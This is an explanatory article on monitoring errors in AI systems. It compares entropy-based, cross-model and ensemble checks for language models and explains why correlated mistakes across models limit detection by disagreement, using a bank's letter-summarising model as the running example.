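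More training data generally helped, but the benefit began to level off at around 10,000 scans in the preprint. In the journal version, according to Carey, 4,592 scans were nearly enough. When only 5% of scans showed a haemorrhage, small networks trained on just 918 scans did best. Fang and colleagues suggest that the large networks had adapted too closely to the full training set, where 41% of scans showed a haemorrhage.

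In a second test, the researchers retrained an open-source detector on half of the public scans and trained the panel on the other half, with similar results. They couldn't ensure this separation for the commercial product, because its maker doesn't disclose the training data. According to the policy brief, the panel's performance differed by patients' gender, age and race. A hospital also needs labelled scans to train a new panel for each task, although language models might extract those labels from existing reports.

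### Tests in live use

All these results come from old scans. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published prospective test in which radiologists use the panel's warnings on new patients. In January 2026, Radiology Partners, a large American group of radiology practices, announced research with the Stanford laboratory that would include continuous monitoring in live clinical settings, but it gave no results. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) finds that direct evidence on monitoring medical AI in live use is limited and comes from few studies.

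The Stanford laboratory has also tried a monitor without a panel, which Carey describes in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*. It measures how far a scan's features are from those of scans that the detector had correctly cleared. In a set of older scans, a commercial detector had missed 206 of 567 haemorrhages, a detection rate of 64%. Using the distance to flag possible misses raised the rate to 75%, or 81% with a looser threshold, and moderately increased false positives.

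## Using one language model to check another

The brain-scan detector and its panel all answered yes or no, so their agreement was easy to count. The bank's rented language model writes summaries of letters, and two correct summaries of the same letter are rarely identical. "She wants €20,000 for a new roof" and "The applicant is asking for a €20,000 loan to replace her roof" mean the same thing but have few words in common. Changing just one word in the first summary, from "roof" to "car", would make it wrong.

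### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

A monitor for text has to compare meanings, which usually requires another model. Most methods use a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers count as equivalent if each follows from the other. Both directions have to be checked because one answer may include a detail that the other leaves out. For example, "She wants a loan for her roof" follows from "She wants a €20,000 loan for her roof", but the second doesn't follow from the first.

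The monitor sorts answers by meaning by comparing each new answer with one representative of every existing group and starting a new group if none matches, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose lists have a cosine similarity above 0.75. With such a threshold, an answer that gives a loan as €20,000 and one that gives it as €200,000 might end up in the same group. The amount of disagreement a monitor finds therefore depends partly on which answers it counts as the same.

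### What a model's own uncertainty can reveal

The signal that requires the least extra computation, almost none, is the model's own token entropy, which measures its uncertainty about each token it generates. To calculate it, the bank needs the model's probabilities, which many endpoints don't return. Token entropy also includes uncertainty about wording. If the model gives "wants" and "needs" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy at that position is 0.69 nats, although either word would be correct.

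Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, ignores differences in wording. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: drawing several answers to the same prompt, grouping them by meaning, and computing the entropy over the groups. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, a group's probability is its share of the answers.

Suppose the bank asks the model ten times what the loan is for. Five answers mean a new roof, three mean a car and two mean paying off debts. The semantic entropy is −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 1.03. If all ten answers mean a new roof, the entropy is zero, even if they are all worded differently.

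SelfCheckGPT, another method from 2023, also draws further answers from the same model and checks whether they are consistent with the original one. For longer texts, a monitor can check one claim at a time. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) draws 25 answers, sorts them by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over these three groups. The entropy is zero when all 25 answers contradict the claim, just as it is when they all support it, so a bank that used it would also need to look at the share of answers in each group.

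None of these signals can detect a confident error. If the model wrongly writes "car" with near certainty every time, its token entropy and semantic entropy are both close to zero, as they would be if "car" were correct. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes semantic entropy as an indicator of confabulations, or made-up statements, and notes that these are only some of the false statements a language model produces.

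### How often repeated answers agree on an error

Self-consistency, which means drawing several answers and keeping the most common one, began as a way to improve accuracy. Many systems now also treat the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this measure with 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The students asked each question 50 times, using questions from the AIME mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options.

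In 77% of GPT-4.1's sets of 50 answers on GPQA, at least 80% of the answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement sets, compared with 52% of all sets, so high agreement was barely informative. It was a better guide for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, especially when that model reasoned step by step, which reduced the error rate in high-agreement sets from 39% to 28%.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. In a separate test with 48 questions, Ding shuffled the options and asked again. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same option text for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. A bank that uses multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options between samples, so that a preference for a position doesn't look like confidence in an answer.

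A small check on newer models gave similar results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answered each of 48 GPQA questions ten times. Its answers reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of such answers were wrong. Ding couldn't control the sampling temperature in this check, and some GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys, which would inflate the error rates.

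Agreement can still save money. Ding simulated a rule that stops drawing answers once a consensus emerges. The rule used about 20 answers per question instead of 50, and the majority answers were as accurate as before.

### A second model's surprise

A second model may find an answer unlikely even if the first was sure of it. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, call the model that writes the answer the generator and the model that checks it the verifier. The verifier reads the prompt x and the generator's answer in a single pass, without writing anything. This gives the probability p_v that the verifier would have assigned to each token yₜ of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For an answer of T tokens,

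cross-model perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ ln p_v(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ).

The value is 1 if the verifier assigns every token a probability of 1, and higher if it assigns some of them a low probability. Suppose the letter asks for money to replace a roof, and each word is one token.

| Generator's answer | Verifier's probabilities | Cross-model perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| a new roof | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 1.16 |
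| a new car | 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 | 3.03 |
| roof replacement | 0.05, 0.8 | 5.00 |

The second row shows a confident error that the generator's own entropy could not reveal. The third answer is correct but has an even higher perplexity, because the verifier assigned a high probability to "a" as the first word. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that the method can penalise wording instead of a mistake.

An error can also be hard to detect in a long answer. If a summary has 30 tokens, of which 29 have a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.05, the perplexity is 1.22, compared with 1.11 if all 30 have a probability of 0.9. The bank could score only the tokens that state the amount and the purpose. On mathematics problems, however, scoring only the final number gave a slightly lower average AUROC over eight pairs of models (0.618) than scoring the whole solution (0.663).

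The same pass also gives the verifier's own uncertainty at each position. With w running over every token in the vocabulary,

cross-model entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_w p_v(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ln p_v(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The verifier's entropy at a position depends on the tokens before it, but not on the token the generator chose there. "A new roof" and "a new car" differ only in the last word, so they have the same cross-model entropy. When the answer is a single letter, cross-model entropy doesn't depend on the generator's answer and only measures how unsure the verifier is about the question. Cross-model entropy can therefore flag a confident error only if the verifier is unsure or if the error makes the following words harder to predict.

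Both measures need only the text of the generator's answer, so the bank could run an open-weight verifier on its own computers to check a hosted model that returns no probabilities.

### How well the second model's surprise works

Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, on up to 2,000 questions from each dataset. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.595 for the generator's own entropy. Cross-model perplexity did better in 12 of 15 pairs of models, but the pairs are not independent tests because they reuse the same seven models.

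On MMLU, the verifier didn't have to be much better than the generator, and its lead in accuracy had no clear relation to the AUROC. The best result, an AUROC of 0.896, came when Qwen 7B checked OLMo 7B, a model of similar size from a different developer. OLMo's own entropy did no better than chance. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, verifiers with a larger lead did work better, probably because a verifier needs to know facts that the generator doesn't.

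The table compares the signals on pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the generator's by more than 5 percentage points. The researchers used TriviaQA both with and without a text to consult. GSM8K consists of multi-step mathematics problems.

| Signal | Extra work for each answer | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's entropy | Almost none | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
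| Generator's perplexity | Almost none | 0.601 | 0.681 | 0.701 | 0.533 |
| Cross-model entropy | Verifier reads the answer | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Cross-model perplexity | Verifier reads the answer | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Verifier's own answer | Verifier writes an answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy | Generator writes ten more answers, which another model groups | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

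On TriviaQA, the second model's surprise was often no better than the generator's own signals. Across all pairs, including those with similar accuracy, one of the generator's two signals was the best of the first four in 6 of 14 pairs on questions with a text and 6 of 15 on questions without one. When Qwen 7B checked Llama 3 8B on questions with a text, Llama's own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.772 for cross-model perplexity. When Qwen checked Mistral 7B, which was about as accurate, cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847.

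The methods that generate further answers have the highest AUROC in every column, but they can take far more computation. Gorbett and Jana estimate that having the verifier write its own answer takes up to T times as much computation as having it read one, where T is the number of tokens, which could be as high as 256 for GSM8K solutions. Semantic entropy multiplies that by another ten. On MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, having the verifier write its own answer takes no more computation than measuring perplexity and works slightly better, so the bank would have little reason to use perplexity there.

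Strong verifiers also account for much of the 0.898 on GSM8K. Qwen 7B solved 90% of the problems and Llama 1B only 37%, so when the two disagreed, Llama was nearly always wrong, and the AUROC was 0.985. A bank with such a verifier could use the verifier's answers instead. Checking with a single pass makes more sense when the bank can't afford to have the better model answer every question.

Asking the verifier directly whether an answer was correct worked poorly, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60 in the main comparison and 0.46 in a separate run on mathematics problems.

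No model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters, and there seems to be no published test of cross-model perplexity or entropy on frontier models. Every verifier was at least as accurate as its generator, so the results don't show what happens when the bank's best available verifier is less accurate than the model it checks. The researchers suggest using the method to monitor deployed models, but they tested it on fixed sets of questions. They didn't test whether a rise in average perplexity would reveal that a model had got worse over time.

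### Comparing the answers of several models

When the second model writes its own answers, the monitor can compare their meaning with the generator's. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first tested how well a monitor could detect errors from one model's answers alone. They drew ten answers to each question, measured how strongly each answer implied every other, and trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict errors from these measurements. The best existing methods performed almost as well as this network, so better formulas for self-consistency are unlikely to help much.

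Adding a second model's answers raised that limit. Using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the verifier increased the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on three sets of questions. Weaker verifiers also helped, but they worked best when their answers were given moderate weight. A weighted average of the disagreement among the generator's own answers and the disagreement between the two models did almost as well as the trained network.

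To save computation, Xue and colleagues call the verifier only when the generator's self-consistency is moderate. The monitor accepts the generator's answers if they clearly agree and flags them if they clearly conflict. The savings were modest, because the monitor still had to call the verifier on 72% to 87% of the questions to keep 95% of the improvement in AUROC.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, object that this rule skips the confident errors. They measure the similarity between answers on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, and define

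epistemic uncertainty = average similarity among the model's own answers − average similarity between its answers and those of other models.

Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.55 to the other models' answers. Its epistemic uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. Hamidieh and colleagues add the model's own inconsistency, 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, to get a total uncertainty of 0.45. The similarity among the model's own answers cancels out, so the total is 1 − 0.55, the average difference between this model's answers and the others'.

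They tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers on ten tasks, with 100 questions per task. Among the 5% of answers on which the models were most consistent, epistemic uncertainty was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Ding's results also suggest that a bank shouldn't accept an answer just because the model repeats it. Xue and colleagues' rule may still be reasonable if the bank cares more about average performance than about confident errors.

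Across all tasks combined, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for the model's own inconsistency. Both used ten answers per question, so the gain didn't come from sampling more answers. For Mistral 7B, the average AUROC over eight tasks was 0.718 for total uncertainty, 0.603 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.584 for semantic entropy. However, SelfCheckGPT did better than total uncertainty on mathematics problems (0.77 compared with 0.61).

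Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Using total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and 0.58 is too close to chance to be very useful.

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) combines semantic entropy with the entropy decomposition described earlier. It pools the groups of answers from several models and computes the entropy of the pool, which is high when each model consistently gives one answer but the models' answers differ. All these methods fail if the second model makes the same error as the first.

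### Disagreement without an error

Models can also disagree when the generator's answer is right. Hamidieh and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty was most useful for tasks where the models tended to be right on the same items, such as translation and answering questions about a given text. In those tasks, correct answers resembled each other and wrong ones varied.

Disagreement among models was a poor sign of error on XSum, a task of writing short summaries of news articles. An article can have many correct summaries, and the models succeeded on different articles. The AUROC of epistemic uncertainty alone was 0.31 for Qwen 7B and 0.37 for Llama 8B, so these models tended to differ more from the others when right than when wrong. Qwen's summaries were judged correct 48% of the time, more than twice as often as Llama's or Mistral's, so a good summary from Qwen often differed from worse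 ones by the other models. The bank's letters are more like this task than like trivia questions.

Models sometimes disagree because the question has no single clear answer. If a letter mentions €20,000 on the first page and €25,000 on the second, two models may each report one of the amounts, and neither has misread the letter. An employee should probably look at that letter, but the bank shouldn't count the case as a model error.

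The bank can avoid many false alarms by asking the models narrower questions. For example, it could have both extract the loan amount and purpose instead of comparing their whole summaries. Software can compare the amounts exactly, and the purposes too if the models choose them from a fixed list. This check would miss other mistakes, such as leaving the applicant's recent job loss out of the summary.

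Differences in style matter most when the bank monitors a model over time. Suppose the provider changes the system prompt so that summaries become longer and more formal. Cross-model perplexity might rise for every letter even though the summaries are as accurate as before. After an alarm, the bank should therefore have someone check a sample of the new summaries against the letters.

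## When models make the same mistakes

A second model can expose an error only by giving a different answer. Suppose the bank has two language models sort incoming letters into four types, and each misclassifies 10% of the letters. If their errors are independent and the three wrong options are equally likely, then when the first model is wrong, the second makes the same error with probability 0.1 × 1/3, or about 3%. Disagreement therefore exposes about 97% of the first model's errors.

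Now suppose the second model is wrong on 60% of the letters that the first gets wrong, and when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option 87% of the time. The second model then repeats 0.6 × 0.87 = 52% of the first model's errors, so disagreement exposes only 48%. The 60% and 87% are illustrative.

| Per 1,000 letters | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 | 60 |
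| Both wrong with the same answer | 3 | 52 |
| Models disagree | 187 | 88 |
| First model's errors exposed | 97 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Wrong answers among those the models agree on | 0.4% | 5.7% |

The disagreement rate in the second column is less than half that in the first, although the models are no more accurate. Reviewing the disagreements wouldn't reveal the problem, because the first model is wrong in slightly more than half of them in both columns. Cross-model perplexity has the same weakness, since a verifier that would make the same mistake gives the wrong answer a high probability.

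### Programs that fail together

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on every input. The computer can take a vote if there are three versions, or detect a difference if there are only two. The Airbus A310's wing-flap control used two programs and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much, as Knight and Leveson note in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The case for such systems rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

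To test whether programs written by different people fail independently, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would be expected to fail on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, including two cases on which eight programs failed.

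Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had followed no prescribed development method, that the testing was inadequate and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to their own study at UCLA, in which six programs had few identical faults. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990. They argued that their programs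 were not of poor quality, since they had failed on only 0.07% of cases on average. They added that the UCLA study had counted identical faults, but a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same case, which different faults can cause.

The reply also cites a NASA experiment with 20 programs that again found that failures were dependent. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in the experiment, and he and Knight both co-wrote the published version, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the statistical question. They claimed only that calculations based on independence could greatly overstate the reliability of voting, not that voting was useless.

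Mark Joseph, another of the critics, raised an objection that does matter for a monitor. He argued that most of the programs can fail without the system producing a wrong result, as long as they fail in different ways. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of an interceptor, but the bank needs only an alarm, which two different wrong answers are enough to raise.

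*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. A vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but if failures had been independent, it would have reduced the average to less than one.

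### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To measure shared errors, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers from two leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models got wrong. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 open models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

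On HELM, a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Comparing their answers would have revealed almost none of those errors.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. For two HELM models from different companies, the paper's regression predicts the same wrong answer on 52% of the questions both get wrong if both models are one standard deviation less accurate than average, and on 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

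Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, called CAPA. It compares the observed agreement c_obs with the agreement c_exp expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

In the simplest version, for models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with K options,

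c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (K − 1).

For the two letter-sorting models, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3 = 0.813. If their errors are independent, κ is 0. In the second column of the table, the models agree on 91.2% of letters, so κ is (0.912 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.53. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its chosen answer. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They found that κ was higher among more accurate models.

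Nobody has established why more capable models make more similar mistakes. The questions they still get wrong may be those with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will be counted as making the same mistake. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Developers also train their models on much of the same public text, but neither study isolated the effect of that overlap.

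Shared errors also mislead a model that grades another model's answers, because it marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. Goel and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 grade free-text answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter version and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

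### Hard questions and bad luck

CAPA corrects for how accurate the models are, but not for some questions being hard for every model. Suppose two models never miss the easy half of the questions, and each independently misses 20% of the hard half. Each has an error rate of 10%, but they are both wrong on 2% of all questions, instead of the 1% expected from their error rates alone. An undetected error is equally bad for the bank whether the models are similar or the letter is hard. But the cause affects the remedy, because a different model may not help with a letter that is hard for all of them.

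The same problem affects forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all of which already had a known answer. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.77 on average. If the three models' errors vary equally, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance only as much as averaging

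3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2

independent forecasts would.

Part of this correlation comes from luck. If an event with a 30% chance happens, every forecaster who said 30% is off by 70 points in the same direction. The human forecasters on Metaculus had a mean squared error of 0.084 on these questions, roughly half that of the models, which suggests that unpredictable outcomes alone could produce a correlation of about 0.5. Some of the rest may reflect news that the humans had and the models lacked. But all three models also made the same mistake of overestimating the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

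### When the majority is wrong

A larger panel doesn't solve the problem if its members make the same errors. All five networks on the brain-scan panel agreed with the detector's wrong answer on 138 scans. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 15 language models on 305 four-option questions. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Cohere's Command R to 90.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 just behind Gemini. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

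Whether voting helps depends on what the bank would do otherwise. Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help, but the vote was ten points better than the average model and beat 11 of the 15. Only someone with labelled questions could have known in advance that Gemini was the best choice. Still, a vote among 15 independent models with this average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time, so the shared errors made the vote much less accurate.

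The paper also reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance or difficulty, and it can be compared with the 60% on HELM only if both figures count pairs of models. If the 87% is the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, two wrong models that guessed at random would average 67%.

If the bank had used the panel to check Gemini, the majority would have been wrong and Gemini right on at least 19 of the 305 questions. A strong model that disagrees with a weaker majority may well be correct, so the bank shouldn't replace that model's answer without checking.

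### Do different models make different mistakes?

Choosing a second model from another developer can make shared mistakes less common, but the effect may be small. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that it reduced agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 points on HELM. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the reduction was about 7 points, and a different base architecture reduced agreement by about 8 more. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers grouped with Gemini's rather than with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same company as Opus.

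More radical changes of architecture may not be enough either. Goel and colleagues concluded from a preliminary analysis that Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, might not make errors much more diverse.

Programs written by language models show a clearer benefit from mixing models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 coding problems in five programming languages. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share of the possible gain fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

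Different training data can help if the shared error comes from the data. A loan-default model trained on another lender's records wouldn't learn the mistakes the bank's clerks made. Different data from the same source may not help much, because in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments it made networks disagree only slightly more often than different starting weights did.

The bank could also train a second model to differ from the first. Making models disagree is easy, but the disagreement is only useful if it occurs where the first model is wrong. If the bank replaced the second model's answer with a random option on 20% of letters in the example with shared errors, disagreement would expose 53 of the first model's 100 errors instead of 48. But it would also flag 167 of the 900 correct answers instead of 40. Goel and colleagues describe making a model less similar without making it less capable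 as an open problem. Detectron avoids this problem because its copies can be wrong on individual cases and still show that a batch is unusual, which is all they have to do.

Knight and Leveson suggested a more targeted approach, based on hardware engineering. Hardware engineers look for causes that could disable several backup systems at once and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different. The bank could look for shared causes in the letters that both models got wrong. If the models often fail when a letter mentions two amounts, clearer instructions about which amount to report may help more than a third model.

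### Choosing pairs by measured diversity

With labelled letters, the bank can measure how many of the first model's errors each candidate repeats. This takes many labels, because only the letters the first model gets wrong count. Among 300 letters, a model with a 10% error rate makes about 30 errors. If a candidate repeats 52% of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so small differences between candidates could easily be due to chance.

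Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a measure that needs no labels. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and used a compression program to compare them. If two texts share patterns, the program can store them together in less space than separately. With C for the compressed length and xy for the two texts joined together, the distance is

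[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they compress to 180 bytes together, the distance between them is (180 − 100)/120 = 0.67. If they compress to 130 bytes together, it is (130 − 100)/120 = 0.25. Part of this distance reflects how often each character occurs, so Tieman and Markou also scrambled every text and subtracted the distance predicted from the scrambled versions. The remainder measures differences in how the models arrange their text.

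They then tested whether this remainder predicted shared errors on ten other sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the answers of the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question match, so that two models don't look unusually similar just because both chose a tempting wrong option. The correction doesn't fully account for questions that are hard for all the models, because it calculates the expected number of joint errors from the models' overall error rates.

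Pairs of models shared fewer errors when their texts differed more. The corrected measure of shared errors, where 0 means no more than expected, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared errors, with the measure at 0.141 at one end of the range and 0.139 at the other. After allowing for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation between text differences and shared errors was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12).

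The relationship is modest. It pointed the same way on all ten sets of questions but was clearly different from zero on only four. It also depended on the scrambling step, since a larger raw distance went with slightly more shared errors. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing pairs this way makes a panel better at catching errors. A bank could use the measure to shortlist pairs, but would still need labels to choose among them.

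### What rising agreement means

Suppose the two letter-sorting models used to agree on 81% of letters and now agree on 91%. If their errors are still independent, the error rate of each has fallen from 10% to 4.5%. If they have instead moved from the first column of the table to the second, each is still wrong on 10%. A monitor that only counts disagreements can't distinguish between these cases, because the agreement rate is the same in both.

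The bank can check the answers on which the models agree to tell whether both models have improved or have come to share their errors. About 0.1% of those answers are wrong if both have improved, compared with 5.7% if they share their errors. The bank could draw 100 letters at random from those on which the models agree and have employees sort them by hand, without seeing the models' answers. If the models share their errors, it should find about six mistakes, and the chance of finding none is 0.3%. If it finds none, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the agreed answers are wrong.

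A bank that reviews only disagreements will never see these errors. To estimate the first model's error rate, it has to combine both groups. In the example with shared errors, the calculation is

0.912 × 5.7% + 0.088 × 54% = 10%,

where 54% is the share of disagreements in which the first model is wrong.

Both explanations can also be true at once, particularly after an upgrade, since more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Suppose new versions halve the error rate from 10% to 5%, but disagreement now exposes 48% of the first model's errors instead of 97%. Errors per 1,000 letters fall from 100 to 50, but those that disagreement misses rise from 3 to 26. The bank should draw a new sample after every upgrade, because the monitor can get worse even when the answers improve.

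For loans, the bank can't check a sample by hand in this way, because the labels arrive months later, and never for applicants it rejects.
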